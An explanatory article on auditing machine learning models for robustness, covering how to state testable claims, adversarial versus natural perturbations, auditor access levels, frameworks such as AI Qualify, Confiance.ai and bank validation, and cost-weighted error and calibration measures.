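# Auditing machine learning models for robustness

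## What does a robustness audit decide?

A robustness audit is a structured judgement of whether the evidence supports a stated claim that a machine learning model keeps working acceptably when its inputs or conditions change. Banks, hospitals and carmakers run such models in places that differ from those where developers built and tested them. The difference can be as ordinary as a new camera or a mistyped number. The verdict applies to one claim about one system, so the same model can pass an audit of how it handles typing errors and fail one of how it handles fraud.

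### Models, features and test data

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from data, unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers choose a general form for the model, such as a neural network. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers in a collection of past cases. The trained model turns new inputs into predictions.

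A lender might use a model to predict whether each loan applicant will repay or default. Each detail of the application that goes into the model is an input feature. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) uses a public dataset of 32,581 loans whose features include the applicant's age, annual income, home ownership, years in employment and the amount requested. Another column records whether the borrower defaulted, and about 22% did.

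Developers usually split such data at random into three parts. They fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose among settings and versions, and hold out the test data until the end. Because the test cases played no part in building the model, its accuracy on them (the share of predictions that are right) is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new cases, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones. The random split makes the test data resemble the training data, so developers can learn almost nothing from an ordinary test score about how the model performs when conditions change.

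*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives examples of how models can fail. One model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by detecting hooks at the edges of the images. During development, another matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease, but it then could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. A held-out test set would expose neither fault if its images had the same hooks or good lighting as the training images.

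A robust model still needs a good ordinary score. A model that predicted repayment for every applicant would be useless to the lender, even though it would be right on 78% of Maurino's loans and no error in any feature could change its predictions.

### The parts of a robustness claim

Calling a model robust leaves out most of what someone would need to check the claim. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the robustness requirement in the EU AI Act, starts from the common definition that small changes in input cause small changes in output. This leaves open which changes, which output and how small, and the paper finds that every answer depends on the system and its use. It reduces the matter to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". It also cites an international standard for neural networks that describes robustness as keeping up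 performance under any circumstances. No model could meet that description because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, mathematical results known as the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every model's performance drops under some conditions.

Freiesleben and Grote give the fuller definition. It has a target (the thing that should stay stable), a modifier (the thing that changes), a domain (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

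d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The "do" notation, which comes from the study of causation, means that someone sets M to the value m. The function d measures how far T moves as a result. Because the definition must hold for every value in the domain, a single value that moves T too far makes the claim false, however unlikely that value is.

Suppose the lender wants the model to cope with mistakes in the income field. Filling in the four parts turns this goal into something an auditor can check. The figures are illustrative.

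| Part | Question | Loan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What must stay stable? | Accuracy on held-out applications |
| Modifier | What changes? | The income reported on the application |
| Domain | How far can it change? | Any error of up to 5%, in either direction |
| Tolerance | How much loss is acceptable? | Accuracy may not fall below 88% |

The claim is now that accuracy stays at or above 88% when reported income is wrong by up to 5%. The 88% is the acceptance criterion, the condition a result must meet to pass. It is a fixed minimum, whereas the formula measures change from a starting accuracy, but converting one into the other is easy. If the model scores 91% on unaltered applications, accuracy can fall by three percentage points. If it scores 87%, the claim already fails on the unaltered applications.

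The choice of target can decide the verdict. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained models on nearly 400,000 loans from the online platform Lending Club. They then altered only features that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and the stated purpose of the loan. One of their methods, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that flips a decision. It cut the accuracy of one model, a transformer, from 82.4% to 77.4%. Over the same test the share of actual defaults that the model caught fell from 75.9% to 50.5%. A lender who had set a five-point tolerance on accuracy would have accepted this result while missing half of its bad loans. (The experiment changed several features at once on a rescaled range, so its numbers do not show the effect of a 5% error in income.)

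A robustness claim should also specify which data contain the errors. Maurino studied errors in loan data too, but added them to the training records and left the test applications clean. Some of those errors improved a model's results. "Robust to errors in income" could describe that experiment or the lender's claim, but evidence for one would not apply to the other.

The auditor also has to decide which inputs belong in the domain. Maurino's dataset includes the loan as a percentage of income, so an error in the reported income would make the lender's percentage wrong too. If the auditor changes the income but not the percentage, the test uses an application that could not exist.

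### Natural and adversarial change

Natural changes arise without anyone trying to defeat the model, such as when an applicant drops a digit or copies a figure from last year's payslip. Adversarial changes are deliberate, as when an applicant who has roughly worked out the model's cutoff adds just enough income to cross it. Some cases fall in between because people change their behaviour in response to the model's use. Freiesleben and Grote mention people who make small financial transactions to raise their credit score, which breaks no rule but still shifts the data away from what the model was trained on.

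An auditor would test the 5% claim differently under each reading. For natural error, the auditor would draw errors from a realistic distribution, some upwards and some downwards, and measure average accuracy. Most applicants are far from the decision threshold, so their predictions would not change. For adversarial error, the auditor would find the most damaging error within 5% for each application separately. As worded, the claim covers any error in the range, so the lender's model has to pass the adversarial test, which is harder. A lender who worries only about typing errors should say so in the claim.

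Random and adversarial changes to the data can also increase opposite kinds of error. When Niewzwaag and colleagues randomly set a share of the feature values to their extremes, the transformer labelled 18,737 applicants as likely defaulters, up from 17,383 on clean data, and rejected more people who would have repaid. Under the DeepFool attack, the number fell to 14,257, and the model approved more people who would default.

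Which kind of robustness matters depends on the setting, even for systems that look alike. Tamponi and colleagues compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, against six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. They trained the other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis, on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. An auditor would learn little about either system's main risk from the other's results.

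### Testing, verification, mitigation and audit

Four activities go under the general heading of robustness work, and only one of them is an audit.

Testing produces observations. For example, a tester might introduce errors into the incomes in the held-out applications, run the model and record an accuracy of 89%. That figure describes how the model performed on those applications with those particular errors.

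Verification proves a property over a whole range of inputs. Suppose the loan model is a logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and income enters the sum only once. As income moves from 5% below the recorded figure to 5% above it, the sum can move in only one direction. If the decision is the same at both ends, it is the same everywhere between them, so two calculations show whether any income in that range would change the applicant's decision. The share of applicants whom the model classifies correctly at both ends is then its exact worst-case accuracy on the test set. This shortcut fails for a neural network, and it can fail for a logistic regression if the loan-to-income percentage is also a feature, because the sum may then both rise and fall within the range.

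In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and other engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries prefer provable guarantees where they exist, but warn that these are harder to obtain and sometimes too conservative to be practical. They also warn that an attacker's failure to find a damaging input does not prove that none exists.

Mitigation changes the model to make it more robust. A common method is adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data. This produces a new model, and the old model's test results don't establish how robust the new one is.

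An audit judges whether all the evidence is enough to support the claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) use this judgement to distinguish auditing from testing, and add that auditors must state its scope and limits. Their list of possible evidence includes logs, monitoring records and documentation as well as test results.

One result from Niewzwaag and colleagues shows why the judgement is a separate step. They gave the transformer adversarial training against a simple attack that shifts each alterable feature by a fixed amount. The retrained model caught 68.4% of defaults on clean applications and 94.4% under that same attack. An auditor should be suspicious of a model that does much better when applicants cheat. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model learning to recognise a pattern left by the fixed shift.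 Their tables suggest, more specifically, that the attack altered only the loans that went bad, because the results for borrowers who repaid did not change at all. If so, the tampering itself would mark out a defaulter, whereas real applicants who go on to repay may exaggerate too. Against random corruption, the retrained model caught 66.4% of defaults, fewer than the original model's 73.9%. The 94.4% is a sound measurement of performance under one attack, but it is weak evidence that the model withstands manipulation in general.

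### What access lets an auditor conclude

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the main levels of access, with partial "grey-box" access in between.

With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit, since it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. It is enough to refute the loan claim, which is false if some set of errors within 5% lowers accuracy on the agreed test applications to 86%. Confirming the claim is harder because, as Casper and colleagues note, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about untried inputs unless the auditor adds assumptions. The two-calculation proof for logistic regression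 assumed that the model really is a logistic regression, which a black-box auditor has to take on trust.

White-box access lets an auditor see a model's parameters and internal computations. The auditor can then calculate gradients, which show how the output responds to a slight change in each feature, and use them to guide the search for failures. In the lending experiment, random corruption, which needs no inside knowledge, lowered the share of defaults caught from 75.9% to 73.9%, while DeepFool, which uses gradients, lowered it to 50.5%. Black-box auditors can do better than random noise by building an attack on a substitute model and trying it on the real one, or by estimating gradients from many queries. Casper and colleagues regard many of these methods as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. A white-box search that finds no failure is therefore stronger evidence of robustness,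 and for some models the auditor can go on to prove robustness.

Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. White-box access often leaves out the training data, so an auditor may inspect every parameter of the loan model and still not know whether the test applications were also in the training set, which would inflate the 88%. Deployment records could show whether 5% is a realistic bound on the errors the lender finds when it checks payslips. Internal results could reveal an earlier test that the model failed. This material lets the auditor judge whether the measurements are relevant to the claim, although it doesn't measure how the model responds to a wrong income.

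Casper and colleagues want audit reports to disclose what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A lender needs to know whether the auditors found no failure in 10,000 queries or showed that no income error of up to 5% can change the decisions examined.

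## Which properties do auditors check, and in what order?

An auditor checking the claim about wrong incomes has one thing to test. Most audits start from a wider question, such as whether a bank should use a model at all, so the auditor needs a list of properties to check and an order to check them in. Consultants, engineers, banks and regulators have each published their own lists. These overlap, but the same words refer to different tests, and each list leaves out something that is essential in another.

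### The AI Qualify workflow

*Ensuring Reliable AI in Real World Situations*, a June 2022 paper from the German branch of the consulting firm Deloitte, describes a software tool called AI Qualify. The tool takes developers and auditors through three steps and turns the results into scores.

AI Qualify begins with "reliability of specification", meaning whether the model works as expected and solves the intended problem. The user sets the risk tolerance at the start, because a regulated credit model needs stricter validation than a low-stakes one. The tool then looks beyond the usual performance metrics, which can make a useless model look good. Deloitte's example is a fraud detector that makes few errors overall because it fits the legitimate transactions, which are the majority, but misses costly frauds. AI Qualify also measures how under-confident the model is when it is right and how over-confident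 it is when it is wrong, and compares the results with those of a benchmark model.

The next step, "stability of features", runs repeated simulations that randomly change the input variables and measures the effect on performance. The tool changes each feature alone and then several at once, since changes that do little harm separately may do a lot together. In the loan model, a small error in either income or the amount requested might change few decisions, while errors in both might push many applicants across the threshold. The tool then ranks the features by risk.

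Auditors check "resilience to edge-case vulnerabilities" last, to find out how much effort it takes to make the model fail. Attack algorithms search for small alterations that change a decision, while a verification method looks for a range of alterations that cannot change it. The result depends on how much noise the user allows the attacks to add. The tool also shows the altered inputs, which can reveal faults that a score would not show. For instance, lowering an applicant's income should never turn a refusal into an approval, so if an attack succeeds that way, the model has learned something false about lending.

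Each criterion receives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and the tool combines the three into an overall robustness score, presumably on the same scale. Deloitte gives neither the weights nor a pass mark. With equal weights, an overall score of 70 could come from three scores of 70 or from 95, 95 and 20, which is one reason to question whether an auditor should combine the scores at all. The overall score is mainly for comparing rival models or successive versions of one model, which doesn't require a pass mark, but an auditor needs one and has to get it from outside the tool.

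The paper uses two of its labels inconsistently. Its opening definitions describe reliability as accuracy that holds up over time, but the workflow's reliability check tests whether the model solves the right problem, and a separate function detects drift over time. The definitions also place edge cases under stability, among the stress conditions in which a model should still perform well, and limit resilience to manipulation. The workflow instead places edge cases under resilience, and the tool uses attack algorithms to look for them.

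An attack algorithm starts from an existing application and alters it until the decision changes. Small changes to ordinary applications are unlikely to produce a high earner with no credit history, which is also an edge case. Deloitte recognises that edge cases arise for different reasons and recommends several datasets to cover them, but none of the workflow's three steps deals specifically with those that arise naturally. An auditor using the workflow as a checklist should add a test for these.

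### The Confiance.ai procedure

Engineers in Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy machine learning for safety-critical systems, developed a narrower procedure, which Awadid and Robert describe in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. An engineer applies it to a trained model before the model is integrated into the surrounding software. The procedure covers only how altering the inputs affects performance. The engineer can start only if the requirement already states the largest tolerable deviation at a given intensity of perturbation.

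The engineer first identifies the type of problem, the type of data and the type of perturbation, which determine the choice of tool. The programme offers several tools, mostly for images and time series. One of them, AIMOS, matches kinds of image noise to physical causes, such as motion blur to a vibrating camera and missing columns of pixels to a failing sensor, which helps the engineer choose perturbations that could occur in practice. The chosen tool alters the test set, runs the model on it and measures performance. The engineer then compares the result with the model's nominal performance, its score on the unaltered test set.

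The next step depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is within the tolerance, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly over, the engineer lowers the intensity of the perturbation and tests again until the loss is small enough. If it is far over, the engineer stops and reports the result, because more testing would not be worth the effort.

Suppose a model inspects photographs of welds and gets 94% of the unaltered test images right. The requirement allows its accuracy to fall by at most 3 percentage points at noise level 15 on a fixed scale, so it must score at least 91% there. These figures are invented. Weld inspection was one of the programme's industrial trials, but the results of those trials are confidential.

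| Noise level | Accuracy | Loss in points | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 94.0% | | |
| 15 (required) | 90.1% | 3.9 | No, slightly over |
| 10 | 91.6% | 2.4 | Yes |
| 5 | 93.2% | 0.8 | Yes |

At noise level 15 the model misses the target by 0.9 points, so the engineer lowers the noise to level 10, where the loss is acceptable. The model still fails the original requirement, and the retest supports only the weaker claim that it loses no more than 3 points at level 10. If cameras in the factory produce noise at level 15, the model is not ready for them. Awadid and Robert leave this distinction implicit, and a careless reader of the final result could easily miss it.

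The engineer could stop at level 10. Awadid and Robert also describe continuing to lower the noise towards zero regardless of the threshold, which shows more fully how accuracy declines. This is better if the claim covers every noise level up to 10, because an unexpected dip in accuracy at level 5 would make the claim false.

The procedure doesn't define "slightly" and "significantly" over numerically. A weld model that scored 70% at level 15 would clearly have failed, but with 88% an engineer could argue for either stopping or retesting, and should have fixed the boundary in advance. The size of the test set matters too. With 1,000 images, the model clears the 91% minimum at level 10 by six images.

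A more serious limitation is that the procedure compares the model only with itself, so it can miss a model that consistently solves the wrong problem. The pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-rays would probably lose little accuracy under mild blur, because the hooks would still be visible. AI Qualify has a step for this kind of fault, and bank validators look for it before they test the model's outputs.

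### How banks validate models

*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring. It draws on more than a decade of practice under guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators check that the data are complete and accurate, that each feature has a sensible connection with the outcome, and that the type of model suits the task. They compare the model with simpler ones to see whether its complexity helps. They also retrain it on different samples of the data and from different random starting points. If the results vary widely, the version the developers chose may have performed well by chance.

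Outcome analysis has its own order of checks, starting with weakness, then reliability, robustness and resilience. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents PiML, a free Python package that implements these checks as tests. Users can load and check data, select features, train a model, interpret it, run diagnostic tests and compare it with other models. A validator can also load a model that someone else trained. The diagnostic tests use only data and predictions, so black-box access is enough to run them.

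After measuring ordinary accuracy, a validator looks for weakness by splitting the data by one or two features to find regions where errors cluster. Sudjianto and Zhang imagine a model that predicts well for people with credit scores between 600 and 750 but badly for those below 500 or above 800. Reliability tests put a range around each prediction, and a wide range marks an uncertain prediction. Robustness tests add increasing amounts of noise to the inputs. Resilience tests measure performance when the mix of inputs changes, for example if a recession brings in more low-income applicants.

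PiML users can run these tests in any order, but Sudjianto and Zhang make the search for weakness the first step of outcome analysis. This order is useful in practice because adding noise may barely change average accuracy even when one small group, such as borrowers with short credit histories, accounts for nearly all of the loss in accuracy. A validator who already knows that the model is weak on that group can check it separately in every later test.

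The sequence has no test for deliberate manipulation, because Sudjianto and Zhang leave model security to a separate paper. This omission could cost a lender money. In the Lending Club experiment, a targeted attack did far more damage than random corruption, and a bank that ran only the four tests would have seen roughly the damage caused by random corruption.

US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but it sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI. It recommends that development begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Validation generally comes before first use, but the guidance allows a bank to use a model sooner if the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell the relevant people about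 the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use.

### A staged internal audit

The procedures so far concentrate on the model and its data. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, give much more attention to the work around the tests. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before a product launches. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The audit is meant to hold products to the company's declared ethical principles, which they stress a technically reliable system can still violate. A robustness audit needs much of the same preparation.

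Two imaginary clients illustrate the stages. One wants photo booths that take a picture when someone smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, with as little contact with the system as possible. In the mapping stage, they find out who built which part and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure.

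Before running any tests, the auditors have identified people whom the smile detector may exclude, including some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common. A tester who began by adding noise to the pictures would have had no reason to look for this failure.

During artifact collection, auditors assemble the documents that the audit depends on. These include a model card, which summarises a model's intended use and performance, and a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created. If the documents do not exist, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so. The auditors learn from the smile detector's datasheet that about 78% of the people in the dataset are 45 or younger.

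In the testing stage, the auditors focus on the failures ranked highest in the earlier analysis. They rate each risk by combining its likelihood, estimated from the tests, with its severity, known from the earlier stages. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the expectations they set during scoping and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger, while the developers of the child abuse tool might abandon it.

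Raji and colleagues also ask what performance is acceptable, but only in the reflection stage, and they leave the answer to future standards. Confiance.ai's engineers need the answer before they start. That order is safer for a robustness audit, because people who have just seen a result of 90.1% can easily persuade themselves that a four-point loss was always acceptable. Internal auditors are more tempted to do this because, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, they share an interest with the organisation they are auditing.

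A company that fixes the threshold early can still change other parts of the test. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends six steps in a non-binding guide for companies: set the requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. If the system is not robust enough, the company goes back to an earlier step and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. For the next round, AESIA suggests changes such as different metrics, redesigned experiments and a corrected analysis. Any of these may be justified, but a company can also keep revising the test until an unchanged model passes, so an auditor should ask for the results of every round.

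### One word, several measurements

These frameworks use the same few words for different tests, and "resilience" causes the most confusion. In AI Qualify, it means resistance to manipulation. *Resilience*, a page in the user guide for the PiML toolbox, uses the word for performance when the distribution of inputs changes. Engineers often use it to mean recovery from a fault. Similarly, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute NIST, describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event.

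| Word | AI Qualify | Bank validation and PiML | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | How much effort it takes to manipulate the model | Performance when the distribution of inputs changes | Return to normal function after an adverse event |
| Reliability | Whether the model solves the intended problem, including how well its confidence matches its correctness | How uncertain each prediction is | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time |
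| Robustness | All three criteria together | Loss of performance when inputs contain noise | Keeping up performance in a variety of circumstances |
| Stability | Effect on performance of disturbing the features | Similar results after rebuilding the model with other samples or random seeds | Not a separate characteristic |

Suppose a lender's contract with a supplier requires a "resilience test". A supplier that uses AI Qualify would report how far someone must alter an application to change the decision. One that uses PiML would report the model's performance on difficult or unusual applications from the existing test set. In PiML's demonstration, on credit data from Taiwan, accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the test keeps only the hardest cases. An engineer who follows NIST's definition might switch off a server and time the recovery. All three tests would meet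 the contract, but the lender could not infer any one of the results from the other two.

The law can be just as ambiguous. One paragraph of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which AESIA reproduces, requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and another requires resilience to attacks by outsiders.

Edge cases also have no settled category, even within Deloitte's paper. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, part of a standard for government agencies, lists simulated edge cases under reliability, along with long stress tests and extreme operating conditions. It is safest to state the exact measurement in the contract and the report. "Accuracy on applicants with no credit history" is much less open to misunderstanding than "resilience" or "edge-case performance".

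### A common order of work

These frameworks each have different steps, but together they suggest an order that suits most robustness audits: scope, claim, data check, tests, diagnosis, verdict, report and reassessment. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so an early omission tends to spoil the work that follows.

Setting the scope means deciding which version of which system the audit covers and what people will use it for. Raji and colleagues borrow this idea from medical devices, where the intended use determines how much scrutiny a product receives. An algorithm that can identify cats in images might also identify tumours, where its errors would have very different consequences. Without a scope, an auditor may test a model thoroughly for a use nobody intends. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

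The claim should follow from the harm that matters most in that use. In one of AESIA's examples, a system separates false reports from true ones. Its worst error is to dismiss a true report, and a few stray words must not cause this error. The developers therefore measure how the output responds to small changes in wording, using new reports made by randomly changing 5% of the words in existing ones. Without a claim, they could still run this test but would not know how many changed classifications were too many.

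Auditors check the data before testing the model because every later figure depends on the test set. People who label images interpret them differently, as Deloitte points out, so a model may score worse for disagreeing with a careless labeller or better for making the same mistakes. Sudjianto and Zhang advise validators to examine outliers in context before removing them. An income of several million, for example, may be a typing error or may belong to a rich applicant. Deleting genuine outliers removes some of the rare cases on which the model is most likely to fail.

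In the testing step, it makes sense to start with quick tests that could end the audit. An auditor can measure nominal performance in minutes, and if it is below the minimum, the audit can stop there. The auditor can then check whether the model solves the intended problem, disturb its features, and try rare and shifted inputs. Attacks and proofs usually come last because they need the most computing power and often white-box access. A good result on one test is a poor substitute for running another. Deloitte describes how developers can follow the same process, reach the same score on the same test data and still get models that behave differently in use, a problem called under-specification. Developers need further tests to find out which kind of model they have.

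Diagnosis establishes why the model failed a test. Suppose the loan model makes many mistakes about borrowers with high debts. If it also made them on the training data, it is probably too simple to capture how such borrowers behave, and Sudjianto and Zhang suggest adding features or letting features interact. If it was almost perfect on the training data, it has probably memorised individual cases, and the developers should simplify it. These remedies are opposites, so developers who skip the diagnosis may make the model worse. Diagnosis is still necessary when auditors use proofs. Deloitte notes that verification can measure a model's robustness without revealing what causes the problem, which is why AI Qualify combines verification with attacks.

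Auditors reach a verdict by comparing the results with the acceptance criterion. A team can collect many measurements without reaching a verdict, especially if its software is better at ranking models than at rejecting them. AI Qualify plots each version of a model by performance and robustness, which shows developers whether a repair has reduced its accuracy. The best version on the plot may still be unfit for use, and someone has to be able to say so and be heard. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and says it requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change.

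A written report lets other people check the verdict. Raji and colleagues want auditors to keep a design history file that lets a later reader reconstruct the key decisions, and to base the final report on that file. In the weld example, the factory manager would not learn of the failure at the required noise level if the report gave only the last result.

Models must be reassessed because a verdict applies to the conditions at the time of the audit. Tests before launch cannot detect decay, the gradual loss of performance as real-world conditions come to differ from the training data. Sudjianto and Zhang describe banks that retest models every quarter or year, and after events such as a new regulation or a change in interest rates, which can alter how borrowers repay. If a bank retrains a decayed model, the retrained model needs a new verdict. Some models update themselves continuously, so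 an auditor has no fixed version to judge. For these, the claim has to cover the updating process too, for example by requiring the model to pass the same tests before each update takes effect.

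## How do auditors test whether the model solves the intended problem?

The first step in AI Qualify, reliability of specification, has a counterpart in the European Commission's instructions to the bodies writing standards for the EU AI Act. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026), the Commission defines accuracy there as a system's ability to perform the task its designers intended, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

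### Counting errors by their cost

Suppose a bank screens 10,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Model A flags nothing. Model B flags 380 payments, of which 80 are frauds and 300 are false alarms. Each missed fraud costs the bank 1,000 euros, and each false alarm costs 10 euros because it takes a phone call to clear up. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the bank flagged every payment.

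| | Model A | Model B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 300 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.8% | 1.0% |
| Cost in euros | 100,000 | 23,000 | 99,000 |

Model A is more accurate than model B and costs over four times as much. Accuracy counts every error equally, so B's 320 errors look worse than A's 100. The bottom row instead multiplies each kind of error by its price:

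cost = 1,000 × missed frauds + 10 × false alarms.

Switching to recall, the share of frauds caught, would not solve the problem, because flagging everything gives 100% recall but costs almost as much as flagging nothing.

Model B catches 80 more frauds than model A but raises 300 more false alarms, so it is cheaper whenever a missed fraud costs more than 3.75 times as much as a false alarm. The assumed ratio is 100, so the auditor can choose B even if the cost estimates are badly wrong.

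The costs of missed fraud and false alarms also determine where the bank should set its cut-off. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, ignoring it costs 1,000p on average and flagging it costs 10(1 − p). Flagging is cheaper once p exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. A developer who left the cut-off at 50%, a common default, would let through payments with a 40% chance of fraud.

RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used, has much the same fault as model A. It estimates whether prisoners will reoffend and return to prison within five years of release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that its predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019 were 71.5% accurate. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 71% accurate, and RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who did.

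Singh and Castillo built a replacement from simple scoring models. Its accuracy is almost the same, at 71.2%, but it misses only 31.1% of reoffenders. It also wrongly flags 27.8% of the people who do not reoffend, up from 5.2%. Overall, it catches about 300 more reoffenders and wrongly flags about 300 more people. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. The bank can price both of its errors in euros, but here missing a reoffender harms a future victim, and wrongly flagging a prisoner may deny them parole.

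### From system needs to model requirements

The bank needs more from its model than a low cost of errors, because the model is only one part of a payment system. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, by Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2026), mostly at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lists properties to help developers work out what the rest of the system requires. The paper treats the trained model, together with the code that prepares its inputs and reformats its outputs, as one component of a larger system.

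Some needs apply only to the whole system but still constrain the model within it. One example is co-existence, a product's ability to share computers with other products without harming their performance. A developer can't test co-existence on the model alone, but can use it to set limits on the model's running time and memory use, then test whether the model meets them.

Lewis and colleagues built their list from 163 quality attributes in three international standards and two earlier studies. They merged duplicates and removed attributes that nobody could test on a component, which left 30 attributes in seven categories. One is robustness, which they define as preserving "functional correctness" under specified faults or conditions. Functional correctness means meeting the performance requirements that come from the system. By this definition, a developer cannot test robustness until someone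 has worked out those requirements.

For the bank, the results might look like this, assuming 10,000 payments a day and invented limits.

| What the payment system needs | Requirement on the model | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and false alarms cost at most 30,000 euros a day | Errors cost at most 30,000 euros on 10,000 held-out payments | Passes, at 23,000 |
| Staff can review 400 alerts a day | Flags at most 4% of payments | Passes, at 3.8% |
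| Payments clear in 300 milliseconds, of which other software takes 200 | Answers within 100 milliseconds on the bank's servers | Untested |
| Screening continues if location data are missing | Errors cost at most 40,000 euros without location data | Untested |

If the bank grew to 20,000 payments a day with the same staff, the limit on alerts would drop to 2%. Model B would then fail even though it hadn't changed, so an auditor needs to know about the system as well as the model.

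Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, call this step requirement encoding. It takes knowledge of the application, because much of the intent behind requirements is unstated. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to weather changes more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. In the Catalan prisons, staff expect a prisoner's risk score to fall as rehabilitation progresses, but a model can be accurate without meeting this expectation. Singh and Castillo turned the expectation into a mathematical constraint on their models, so no prisoner's score can rise because of progress.

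Many developers still focus on accuracy. Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test. Predictive quality, mainly accuracy, came up 24 times in 128 answers, three times as often as any other property, and most other properties came up once or twice. The sample is small, and the question combined what people test with what they think they should test.

### Confidence when right and when wrong

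The bank's 1% cut-off works only if the model's probabilities are trustworthy. Deloitte took AI Qualify's checks for over-confidence and under-confidence from Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, who score each answer by the confidence C that the model attached to it:

trust = C^α if the answer is right, and (1 − C)^β if it is wrong.

A confident right answer scores near 1, and a confident wrong answer scores near 0. Wong and colleagues set both exponents to 1 but suggest raising β where confident errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

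Researchers tested four image-recognition networks on 2,500 photographs. ResNet-50 was the most accurate, at 75.6%, and had the highest overall trust score, 0.776. It was also the most confident when wrong, with an average confidence of 0.565 on its errors. MobileNet-V2 had a lower overall trust score, 0.739, but its average confidence on errors was also lower, at 0.493. Auditors should therefore report confidence on right and wrong answers separately, since high accuracy can raise the overall score enough to hide overconfidence on errors.

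With both exponents at 1, the combined score also has a worse fault, because tuning a model to raise it would train the model to be overconfident. For example, if a network is right on 80% of a group of images and reports 80% confidence, its average trust is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it reports 100% confidence, the average rises to 0.80.

The *Reliability* page of PiML's user guide describes a measure without this fault, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The well-calibrated network scores 0.16 and the overconfident one 0.20.

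Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Auditors often summarise it as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the N test predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, accₘ is the share that are right and confₘ is their average confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

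| Average confidence | Predictions | Share right | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 300 | 74% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 | 5.0 |

The ECE is 7.8 percentage points, and most of it comes from the model's most confident predictions. The figure depends partly on how the auditor chooses the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out.

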